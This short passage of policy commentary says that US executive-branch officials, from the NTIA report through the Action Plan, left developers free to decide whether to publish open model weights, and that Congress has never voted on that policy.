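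Executive branch officials had to decide how to treat open weights, and from the NTIA's report to the Action Plan they let developers choose whether to publish them. Congress has never voted on that policy.
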